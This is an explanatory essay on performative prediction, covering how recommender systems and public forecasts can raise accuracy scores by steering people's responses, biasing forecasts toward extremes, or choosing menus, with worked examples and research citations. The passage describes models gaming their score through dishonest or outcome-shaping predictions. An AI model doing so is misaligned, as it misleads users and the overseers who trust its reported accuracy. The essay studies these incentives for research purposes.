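# Why an accuracy score can be gamed when the system influences the responses it is scored on

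## How a system that learns from people's choices is scored

Recommender systems are programs that choose which videos, songs, products or posts to show each person, usually by predicting how that person will respond. The companies that run them, such as streaming services, online shops and social networks, score them by how closely the predictions match what people went on to do, or by how much time people spend on the service. Engineers then use the same score to train the next version. This method has a structural weakness because a recommender also influences what people do, so its score can rise even if it has learned nothing more about them. Economists and sociologists encountered a version of this problem long before recommenders existed, in forecasts that changed the events they predicted.

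### The loop

A video service might have a hundred thousand titles and a home page with room for ten. When a viewer opens the page, the system predicts how likely she is to click on each title and fills the page mostly with the titles it predicts she is most likely to click. Those ten titles are the *menu*, the set of options the system shows a user at one moment. The *response* is what she does with the menu, such as clicking a title, watching it to the end, giving it a thumbs-up or closing the page. The service records the response beside the prediction and uses many such pairs to compute the *score*, the number that training or selection improves.

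Suppose the system gave a cooking programme a 70 per cent chance of a click. A common score for that prediction is squared error, which counts a click as 1 and no click as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the prediction. If the viewer clicks, the error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09; if she does not, it is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. The lower the average error over millions of predictions, the more accurate the system. An update then adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its predictions for the recorded cases closer to the recorded responses, and the adjusted model picks the next menu. A service may instead score total engagement, such as hours watched, in which case a menu does well if people keep watching, whether or not any prediction was right.

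*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) separates responses users give before consuming an item from those they give after. Views, clicks and purchases mostly come before. They are plentiful because the service only has to watch, but they are a weak sign of liking. Many confirmed buyers on Amazon, for example, later leave one-star and two-star reviews. Ratings come from people who have tried the item, but the service has to interrupt them to ask. Services treat both kinds of response as "ground truth", the machine-learning term for the correct answers that predictions should match.

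### Three ways to learn from the score

Services can improve a recommender by several methods, which differ in how the system's influence over viewers enters the result. In *supervised learning*, engineers collect a log of past cases, each with a description of the viewer and the title and the response that followed. An algorithm then adjusts the model to match its predictions to those responses as closely as possible. The log stays fixed during training, so the model's predictions can't change the responses in it. The influence enters afterwards, when the trained model picks menus and the responses to those menus fill the log for the next round. Economists call a quantity endogenous if it arises inside the system under study, so feedback that a system's own outputs have partly caused is *endogenous feedback*. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey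 of recent theory on predictions that change the distribution of the outcomes they are about, the standard theory of supervised learning excludes such feedback because it assumes that no model's predictions affect the process generating the data. In practice, engineers see the data drift and retrain the model.

*Reinforcement learning* learns from rewards and needs no log of correct answers. The algorithm tries actions, which here are menus, and receives a reward after each, such as minutes watched. It searches for the rule for choosing menus that collects the most reward over a sequence of visits. Suppose that a page full of cliffhanger serials on Monday brings a viewer back on Tuesday for a longer session. A supervised learner fitting Monday's clicks ignores Tuesday, but a reinforcement learner that counts reward across both days can credit Monday's menu with Tuesday's minutes, and so becomes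 more likely to show such a menu again. It can therefore be rewarded for menus that change the viewer's habits in ways that bring more minutes.

*Live testing*, also known as A/B testing, compares whole versions of the system. The service randomly assigns viewers to version A or version B, runs both for a few weeks, and keeps the version with the higher score. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' scores is a sound estimate of the version's effect on the score. But that estimate combines all the ways the version affects the score. Version B may win because it predicts tastes better or because its layout makes people click more on whatever is at the top, and the service keeps B in either case. Live testing can therefore select a version for its influence on clicks, even if each version contains only a supervised learner trained to predict just the next click.

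### What a choice is evidence of

A click can serve as the correct answer only if people's choices indicate what they want. This idea draws on the economic concept of *revealed preference*, which is what an observer infers a person wants from her choices. Economists explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them until Vilfredo Pareto objected, early in the twentieth century, that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. He argued that economics should keep to rankings of better and worse. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The prevailing view still treats a preference as a person's own ranking of the options, which underlies her choice and helps explain it.

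Samuelson defines preferences by choices, so a system that could predict every choice a person makes would have a complete description of her preferences. But the definition works only if the choices are consistent. As logicians use the term, strict preference rules out preferring both A to B and B to A. If a viewer picks the documentary when it is at the top of the page and the comedy when that is at the top, her choices define no single ranking, and a good part of what the service has recorded is the effect of its own layout.

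On the psychological view, a click is evidence of a preference, much as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature. The reading is useful because the temperature was there beforehand and the thermometer barely changes it. Scoring a system on people's responses likewise assumes that their choices reflect something that existed before the system acted. For ratings, Adomavicius and colleagues call this preference independence, which means that a rating should depend only on the user's judgement of the item and not at all on the system's prediction. They also require representativeness, which means that the recorded cases should be an unbiased sample of all possible user-item pairs. A service relies on independence both to check its old predictions and to train the model that makes new ones, because it uses the same ratings for both. Adomavicius and colleagues argue that recommenders,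 by their nature, put both independence and representativeness at risk.

### Forecasts that people act on

A weather forecaster who announces a 70 per cent chance of rain does not affect whether it rains. If it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives that figure, her record is evidence that she knows something about the weather. But when a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up, which makes the forecast self-negating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a video recommender as the opposite case. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The visitor need not even see the prediction, because the site acts on it when it arranges the page.

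A forecast cannot bring about just any outcome. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, uses *self-fulfilling* to mean that a public forecast changes behaviour in ways that make the forecast outcome more probable. The size of this effect is hard to measure because donors and journalists who watch a candidate's price on a prediction market also watch polls and debates. Isolating the effect of the price requires an event that moved the price and nothing else.

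The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that the problem made economic forecasting impossible. He wrote a book on the subject in the 1920s while staying at Harvard, where a forecasting service sold predictions based on regular patterns in business data. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of the early forecasters, quotes his claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same, so the guessing never ends. Morgenstern thought the problem could only be worse in an economy, where many people react to one another.

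Morgenstern worried about forecasts that fail because people believe them, while the sociologist Robert Merton was more interested in forecasts that succeed for that reason. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails. By contrast, Merton remarks, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. His definition requires the belief to be false at the start and to provoke behaviour that makes it come true. He mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. He was most troubled that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

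Merton's main example, racial discrimination, closely resembles a system that trains on its own results. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that employers offered them during strikes, and the unionists could then cite this as support for their claim. Their observations were accurate, but their own policy had produced the behavior they observed. As evidence that the policy caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them.

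Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turns that reasoning into a general test. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. The teacher may have noticed a real gift, or may have taught her better because of high expectations. To distinguish the two, Biggs considers what would have happened if the teacher had believed the opposite. The belief helped cause the pupil's success if she would then have done badly, but only reflected her ability if she would have done well anyway. Researchers have tested this by telling teachers that certain pupils, chosen at random, showed unusual promise, then comparing those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. Without such an intervention, the two cases look the same to people in the classroom. Biggs includes this confusion in the definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires that at least some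 of those involved take the outcome as a sign that the belief was true from the start.

### Can a public forecast be right?

Two papers published in 1954 used mathematics to answer the pessimists. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with price forecasts, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a public prediction from a private one, which the forecaster keeps to herself and which does not affect the outcome. If P is a public prediction and R(P) is the outcome that results from publishing it, the prediction is correct when P = R(P). Such a prediction is called a *self-fulfilling prediction*, and P is a fixed point of R.

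Suppose a candidate would get 30 per cent of the vote if the published forecast gave her 0 per cent, and every ten points in the forecast add four points to her result because some voters like to back a winner. If the forecast is P, her result is R(P) = 0.3 + 0.4P. A forecast of 40 per cent is wrong, because it produces a result of 46 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent adds 20 points to her result, bringing it to exactly 50 per cent, so the forecast is correct even though it moved votes.

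The general argument requires that the outcome stay within bounds, as a vote share does between 0 and 1, and that R be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If the forecast is plotted along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, the curve of R runs from the left edge to the right edge and must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. For several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a point.

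Continuity does not always hold. If every driver takes a road when the forecast says it will be less than half full, and every driver avoids it otherwise, then no forecast of how full it will be can come true. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the sociologist Richard Henshel concluded in 1995 that the theorem rarely applies because the smooth reactions it assumes are so unlike social life. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases at least one correct prediction conceptually exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that even then a forecaster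 may never find it, because she would have to know R, which includes how far people will believe her.

The cases in which the 1954 result does hold are a problem for anyone who wants to use accuracy as a test of understanding. In Merton's bank example, a forecast that the bank will stand and a forecast that it will fail would each come true if everyone believed it. Palacio-Vera models a population of "trackers", people who do whatever they expect the others to do, and finds that a fully trusted forecaster can make a correct public prediction even where no correct private one is possible. Her success would then depend on her credibility, since she knew nothing about the outcome apart from her own announcement.

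A forecaster who cares about her score can also have reason to publish something other than the result she expects. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) examines forecasts that a policymaker reads and acts on. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will react, she allows for the reaction and her forecast is unbiased. If she is unsure of the reaction, the forecast with the lowest squared error is generally biased. Suppose inflation would be 10 per cent if the central bank did nothing, and the bank is equally likely to ignore the forecast or to cut inflation by one point for every point forecast. The unbiased forecast is 6.7 per cent, and its average squared error is 11.1. A forecast of 6 per cent is too low on average, since inflation then averages 7 per cent, but its average squared error is only 10. The lower forecast scores better partly because it provokes a smaller reaction,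 which makes inflation easier to predict.

The video service can do the same without anyone intending it. Suppose that at first 70 per cent of the viewers who see the cooking programme click on it, and the system predicts 70 per cent for each of them, which gives an average squared error of 0.21. A year later it predicts 90 per cent, 90 per cent click, and the error is down to 0.09. The system may have learned which viewers like cooking and stopped showing the programme to the rest. Or the service may have moved the programme to the top of the page under a larger picture, so that people with the same tastes click more often. The log would contain the same predictions and the same rate of clicks either way, so we can't tell from the score which happened.

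## Why the score comes to depend on the system's own outputs

A system's influence on people makes its score open to gaming only if some of the changes in their behaviour raise the score and training favours those changes. The argument has four premises:

1. The service computes the score from people's responses.
2. Those responses depend partly on the system's outputs.
3. Of the responses that the system could bring about, some score better than others, for instance because they are easier to predict.
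4. Training or selection favours whatever raises the score.

If all four are true, some changes to the system would raise its score by changing what people do, and training or selection favours those changes just as it favours better predictions. The system then has an *incentive* to *steer*, meaning that steering would raise its score, whether or not a learner ever finds that behaviour. The word "incentive" describes the score and the people behind it, and doesn't imply that the system has motives. The argument therefore doesn't show that every learner will steer, because that depends on how the learner searches.

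### Where the argument can fail

A service could score its predictions against something other than its users' responses, such as the choices of people who had never seen its recommendations. Influencing users' clicks would then not raise the score.

The argument also fails if outputs have no effect on responses, just as a forecast has no effect on the weather. Most of the mathematics of scoring forecasts assumes there is no such effect. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, while most later work relies on it without stating it.

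The premise that some responses score better than others can be false even when a system has a great deal of influence. Suppose a service predicts how many minutes people will watch each video, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of actual viewing because the service places videos with higher predictions more prominently. Suppose also that viewing times vary around their average by the same amount, whatever that average is. An accurate prediction of 20 minutes then has the same expected squared error as an accurate prediction of 5 minutes, so the system gains nothing by moving people from one to the other. With clicks, the expected error depends on how likely people are to click. If a viewer clicks with probability q, even predicting q exactly gives an expected squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 50 per cent and 0.09 when q is 90 per cent. Pushing people towards almost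 always or almost never clicking therefore makes them easier to predict.

Training may not favour everything that would raise the score once the system is in use. Fitting a model to a fixed log of past clicks doesn't reward it for clicks it would cause later, but live testing does favour a version that makes its users more predictable.

Where the argument holds, the incentive has no particular connection with what is good for people, and a model can score better when its prediction harms someone than when it helps. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and a high-risk prediction prompts follow-up care that may prevent the return. The other predicts which patients will die, and a high-risk prediction may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment,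 which can cause the death. Suppose each model gives a patient an 80 per cent risk, and this would be accurate if nobody acted on it. The expected squared error would then be 0.16. If follow-up care cuts the risk of return to 40 per cent, the error rises to 0.40. If withdrawing treatment raises the risk of death to 95 per cent, the error falls to 0.07.

### Learning and steering

The notation that most researchers now use comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field. They write θ for a model, meaning the full set of adjustable numbers inside it, and z for one recorded case together with its response. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on that case, such as its squared error. In place of the fixed data distribution D of ordinary supervised learning, Perdomo and colleagues put D(θ), the distribution of cases and responses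 that results when an institution puts model θ into use. A model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that it gives rise to:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data, so there are two ways to lower the result. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D, and suppose that a service replaces an old model φ with a new model θ. The change in performative risk is then

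PR(θ) − PR(φ) = [Risk(θ, D(φ)) − Risk(φ, D(φ))] + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first bracket changes the model and keeps the data fixed, a route Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. The second, which they call steering, changes the data and keeps the model fixed.

The cooking programme's error fell from 0.21 to 0.09 as the predictions and the click rate both rose from 70 to 90 per cent. Suppose the service only moved the programme to the top of the page. The new model's prediction of 90 per cent would have had an error of 0.25 on the old data, so the learning term is 0.25 − 0.21 = +0.04, a small deterioration. The steering term is 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16, which more than accounts for the improvement. Suppose instead that the service had left the page alone and discovered that half the viewers click 95 per cent of the time and the other half 45 per cent. Predicting each group correctly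 would reduce the average error from 0.21 to about 0.15, and all of that improvement would be learning.

A service can estimate the learning term before launch by running the new model on the old log, but it can find the steering term only by putting the model into use and seeing what people do. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, a conference tutorial, use this to speed up the search for good models, since only the effect of the changed data remains unknown.

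The split depends on the order of the two steps. If the data change first and the model second, the cooking programme's improvement of 0.12 divides into 0.08 from steering and 0.04 from learning. The split also assumes that only the model changes the data. In a hospital, the population also ages, and Fybish and Susnjak distinguish such exogenous shifts from the endogenous ones that a model causes. The basic theory also treats people as having no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. Later researchers dropped that assumption and let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model.

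Steering in this sense can be benign. If a service's score is hours watched, the loss depends only on what people do, not on what the model predicted, so the learning term is always zero and every improvement comes through changes in the data. The service can change what a viewer does by finding her a film she loves or by keeping her up until three in the morning. Both count as steering under the formula, and telling them apart requires a measure of what is good for her, which the score does not contain.

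### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues define two possible goals for an institution. A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data D(θ_S) that it produces, so it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) over all θ. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each candidate θ is judged on the data that the candidate itself would produce.

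An optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but it need not be stable. Stability is much easier to check, because an engineer needs only the data from the model in use. She would have to know how every other model would perform after people had reacted to it to confirm that a model is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give anyone a reason to doubt it.

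Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the system's influence is weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues write ε for how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ for how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β for how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a unique stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If the influence is stronger, retraining may never settle. For the road that drivers take only when the forecast says it will be less than half full, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1. The best forecast is a half, because it is always wrong by a half and every other forecast is wrong by more.

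In the election forecasts of the 1950s, the distinction between stable and optimal hardly mattered. The published forecast exactly determined the vote share, so a forecast that came true had no error, and no other forecast could beat it. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when the outcome is still uncertain after the forecaster accounts for her own influence, as with a single viewer's click.

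### A forecast worked through

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a play will sell out its opening night. If she says 0, the true chance is 30 per cent. Some people buy tickets when they expect a hit, so every ten percentage points in her forecast add five to the true chance. The true chance is therefore f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If the play sells out, her squared error is (1 − p)², and if it doesn't, her squared error is p². Weighting these by their probabilities gives f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p², which rearranges to

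(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term is the squared distance between the forecaster's report and the true chance of the event. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which would remain even if she reported the true chance exactly. A weather forecaster can't change the second term, but here it depends on p, so the forecaster can.

An honest forecast has to match the chance that results from publishing it, so p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. This is the only self-fulfilling prediction. Its miss is zero, and its expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For any forecast p, the miss is 0.09 − 0.3p + 0.25p² and the unpredictability is 0.21 + 0.2p − 0.25p². The squared terms cancel, leaving a total expected error of 0.30 − 0.1p. This falls as the forecast rises, so a forecast of 1 scores best.

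| Forecast p | True chance f(p) | Miss | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The forecaster with the best expected score says the play is certain to sell out, though she knows the chance is 80 per cent. Exaggerating adds 0.04 to the miss but takes 0.08 off the unpredictability, because an event with an 80 per cent chance is easier to predict than one with a 60 per cent chance. Her forecast is dishonest, and it also steers the outcome. A separate check of how often her "certain" plays sell out would expose the dishonesty, because only 80 per cent of them would. Her average squared error would not expose it, and would be lower than an honest colleague's.

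This example illustrates both solution concepts. A forecaster who starts at 0 and always reports the frequency she last observed will say 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, halving her distance from 0.6 each time. This retraining brings her toward the stable forecast of 0.6, which is honest. She would reach 1 only if she searched across forecasts and judged each one by its own consequences.

### Why the honest forecast is rarely the best

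The sold-out play is not a freak case. To see why, take the slope of the expected error as the forecast changes:

2(p − f)(1 − f′) + f′(1 − 2f),

where f′ is the strength of the influence, that is, how much the true chance rises for each unit added to the forecast. At an honest forecast p equals f, so the first part vanishes and f′(1 − 2f) remains. Unless this is zero, the forecaster can improve her score by moving away from honesty in one direction or the other. It is zero only if her forecast has no influence at that point or if the true chance is exactly one half. For the play it is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.1, so raising the forecast lowers the error.

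A small exaggeration adds very little to the penalty for missing, because that penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration. Exaggerating by one percentage point adds only 0.0001, while the unpredictability changes in direct proportion to the exaggeration. In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) use the same split into miss and unpredictability to work out which way the best forecast shifts. It shifts towards 0 or 1 when people follow forecasts, and towards the middle when they react against them, because a forecast near 0 or 1 would then provoke a reaction that made the event harder to predict.

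The size of the exaggeration depends heavily on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. If the honest forecast for the play is still 60 per cent but every ten points in the forecast add only two points to the true chance, the best forecast is about 63 per cent and the true chance about 61 per cent. If ten points add four, the best forecast is 80 per cent and the true chance is 68 per cent. At five points the best forecast is 100 per cent, and Tsoy and colleagues prove that from there on the best forecast is always an extreme one. They also find that a forecaster who ignores her influence and repeats the last observed frequency does not drift if she starts at the honest forecast and people follow her. Her error is higher than that of the best forecast, though by only 0.008 in the four-point case.

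The score can be gamed even when the true chance is exactly one half, because the zero slope there can mark a maximum of the expected error as well as a minimum. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give an example with two identical groups of people. Left alone, or given a forecast of 50 per cent, each group has a 50 per cent chance of some outcome. For every ten points that a forecast moves away from 50 per cent, the true chance moves six points in the same direction. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50 per cent for everybody, which is honest and has an expected error of 0.25. Forecasting 100 per cent for one group and 0 per cent for the other makes the true chances 80 and 20 per cent and lowers the error to 0.20. The accurate forecast that the groups are alike has the highest expected error of any forecast of this kind, and a model can score better by forecasting a false difference that the forecasts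 then partly create.

### Whether a better scoring rule would help

Another way of scoring forecasts might do better than squared error. A *scoring rule* gives each forecast a score once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster whose forecast can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to such rules when forecasts do affect outcomes.

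They found that for every strictly proper rule, people might respond to forecasts in a way that leaves exactly one honest forecast but lets another forecast score better. This is true even if the outcome always moves by less than the forecast does. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability is zero that any forecast short of certainty is both honest and optimal. The function's slope at an honest forecast would have to be exactly zero, which almost never happens by chance.

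Oesterheld and colleagues prove limits on how dishonest the best forecast can be. For squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best forecast and the true chance is at most the maximum strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. When every ten points in the forecast for the play add four to the true chance, the best forecast is 80 per cent and the limit is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, which is also the actual gap. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from dishonesty. With more influence the gap can be large. In 948 runs of a simulation with five possible outcomes and random linear responses, the best forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the honest forecast, measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities.

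With only two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a specially designed rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule makes the stakes very uneven, so a small error may lower the score exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence when the influence is small.

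Even if a rule enforced honesty, the score could still favour some honest forecasts over others. In their example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the response function has three self-fulfilling, and therefore honest, predictions at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster restricted to honest forecasts would do better to avoid 60 per cent, but would be indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. Without that restriction, she would do best to announce that a run is certain. The chance of a run would then be 94.6 per cent and her expected error 0.054, while the best reassuring forecast, at around 3 per cent, has an expected error of about 0.078. Her preference for forecasting a run comes entirely from the shape of the depositors' reaction.

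Oesterheld and colleagues instead recommend a training procedure that treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while it looks for the best forecast, and repeats the search as new outcomes arrive. This procedure can settle only on an honest forecast. If there are several, the one it reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, retraining leads to 10 per cent from any starting forecast below 60 per cent, and to 90 per cent from any above it. The system no longer has an incentive to pick the convenient outcome, though its forecast still influences what happens.

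### The theory in 2026

In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) report that stability and optimality are unrelated in general, and that an optimal model is usually much harder to find. To find one, an institution must explore how people would react to many different models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that most papers on the subject still aim at stable models, because optimality requires much stricter conditions.

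Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss is well behaved, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most a constant times the strength of the influence, so a stable model, the easier target, is good enough when influence is weak. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that stable models can be far from optimal. They also identified conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so that a simple search can find its minimum. For a common family of responses, according to Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, convexity is guaranteed only while the influence is below half the level at which retraining may stop converging. The case of the two identical groups falls between those two levels, and retraining there converges smoothly to the worst forecast available.

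Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies how much a system can still learn about people while it is influencing them. Hardt assumes that the average time people spend on a video is the sum of a part that reflects its quality and a part proportional to the predicted time, because the service displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If a video's quality accounts for 10 minutes and each predicted minute adds half a minute, the prediction settles at 20 minutes after repeated retraining. If quality accounts for 8 minutes, it settles at 16. Both predictions are double what quality alone would produce, but they rank the videos correctly. If each predicted minute added a minute and a half, the predictions would grow without limit under ordinary retraining. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty on large predictions makes them settle at values proportional to the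 part that reflects quality, however strong the influence. A system can therefore sometimes learn what people would have wanted without its influence, even when its predictions affect their behavior.

The result about proportions depends on the service having equal influence over every video. Hardt also shows that the order can change when the influence differs between videos. If each predicted minute adds 0.2 minutes for the video worth 10 and 0.5 minutes for the video worth 8, the first settles at 12.5 minutes and the second at 16. The worse video ends up with more minutes because its viewers are easier to influence, even though the service only retrained on accurate data.

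*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a service that tests a model on a sample of people before releasing it to everyone. In the worst case, the predictions cause outcomes in the sample to match them and outcomes in the wider population to contradict them, so the model does very well on the test and fails after release. The paper proves limits on how large this error can be and illustrates them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, using a model that predicts which job seekers will stay unemployed and so helps decide who gets training. The more people get training because of the predictions, the weaker the guarantee that what the model learned holds for the whole population.

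The theory mainly lacks evidence about how real people respond to real models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records responses to a whole range of deployed models. Collecting one would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical, because researchers would have to deploy many different models and wait for people to adapt to each. Most experiments instead start from an ordinary dataset, such as credit records, and add a reaction that the researchers made up.

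## Choosing the menu: how selecting the options raises the score

A service can raise its accuracy by changing which questions it asks, without changing anyone's tastes or their answer to any given question. Suppose a system shows a viewer two titles at a time and predicts which one she will pick. On a close pair, such as two thrillers she likes about equally, it is right 55 per cent of the time. On a lopsided pair, such as a thriller and a gardening programme, it is right 95 per cent of the time. If half the menus are close pairs and half are lopsided, its accuracy is 75 per cent. If the service makes nine menus in ten lopsided, accuracy rises to 91 per cent. The system predicts each pair exactly as well as before, so the whole gain comes from the choice of menus.

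The system also learns less from lopsided pairs. In the standard statistical model of choice, the information that one answer gives about the strength of a preference is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the viewer picks her favourite. This is 0.2475 for the close pair and 0.0475 for the lopsided one, so the system needs about five answers on the lopsided pair to learn as much as it would from one on the close pair. Since q(1 − q) is also the expected squared error of a prediction of exactly q, the menus with the lowest expected error are the least informative.

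Whether a real service gains in this way depends on which prediction it scores. If it shows a viewer ten titles she likes, it is harder to predict which one she will pick but easier to predict that she will watch something.

### What a choice reveals

When the viewer picks the thriller over the gardening programme, the service learns something about how she ranks those two titles. It learns nothing about a documentary that was not on the menu. The standard model, known as the logit, makes this explicit. It gives each title i a utility u_i, a number for how much she likes it, and sets the probability that she picks i from menu C at

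P(i | C) = exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_j), with the sum running over every title j in C.

The formula includes only the titles she was offered, so her choice is no evidence about the others. Adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, so her choices show only the differences in utility between titles.

The sum has to run over the options she actually considered, and an observer may misidentify them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, fuller pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

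A video service makes the same mistake if it treats titles below the edge of the screen as titles the viewer rejected. Suppose the page has three comedies at the top and seven documentaries further down, and the viewer picks a comedy without scrolling. The service starts with equal odds that she is a documentary lover, who is three times as likely to pick any given documentary as any given comedy, or a comedy lover with the opposite tastes. A documentary lover who saw all ten titles would pick a comedy 12.5 per cent of the time, and a comedy lover would pick one 56 per cent of the time. By treating all ten titles as seen, the service calculates an 82 per cent probability that she is a comedy lover. But she saw only comedies, so her click is no evidence of which type she is.

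Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from such mistakes in simulations where a robot watched a person choose a route across a grid with patches of lava, then planned its own route from the preferences it inferred. In half or more of the cases, the robot's plan was as good as it would have been without the mistake. When both the real and the assumed set of routes included the best one, assuming too many routes helped about as much, on average, as assuming too few hurt. The worst cases arose when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could take the best route and also left out some routes she could take. Her choice could then be the worst of the routes the robot considered, which led it to infer that she liked lava and long journeys. The average loss was about nine times as large as when the robot only assumed too many routes.

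They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options. This advice is less useful for a recommender because assuming too many options is the error in the peanut example. A service at least knows what it put on the page, even if it can't tell what the viewer noticed.

### Menus matched to people

Even a service that knows which options each person saw can draw the wrong conclusion if it chose those options to suit the person. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, give an example in which people choose pets. A quarter are cat people, who pick a dog 25 per cent of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick a dog 75 per cent of the time. Adding a fish to the menu changes nobody's choice. But three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of the dog people also see a fish. As a result, people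 pick the dog 50 per cent of the time without the fish on the menu and 70 per cent of the time with it. A model fitted only to the menus and choices will make it look as if the fish makes dogs more attractive.

This false conclusion improves the model's predictions as long as the same kinds of people keep getting the same menus, because people who see a fish on the menu are more likely to be dog people. If everyone saw the same menu, 62.5 per cent would pick the dog, whether or not the menu included the fish.

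Tomlinson and colleagues then simulated 10,000 choices among 20 items, matching the menus more and more closely to people's tastes. As they did, three of their four models got better at predicting choices from matched menus and worse at predicting choices from random ones. The fourth did not get worse on random menus, but it had the correct form and full information about the people choosing, which no real service has. The simulation comes close to showing directly that selecting the options can raise the score, since the accuracy a service would measure rose while the models got worse at predicting what people would choose elsewhere.

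They found signs of the same problem in hotel bookings on Expedia. In models fitted to the raw data, high prices appeared to put guests off strongly, but this effect became much smaller when they corrected for which hotels each guest had seen. Their explanation is that the site already lists hotels that suit the guest, who can then take the cheapest.

### Data missing not at random

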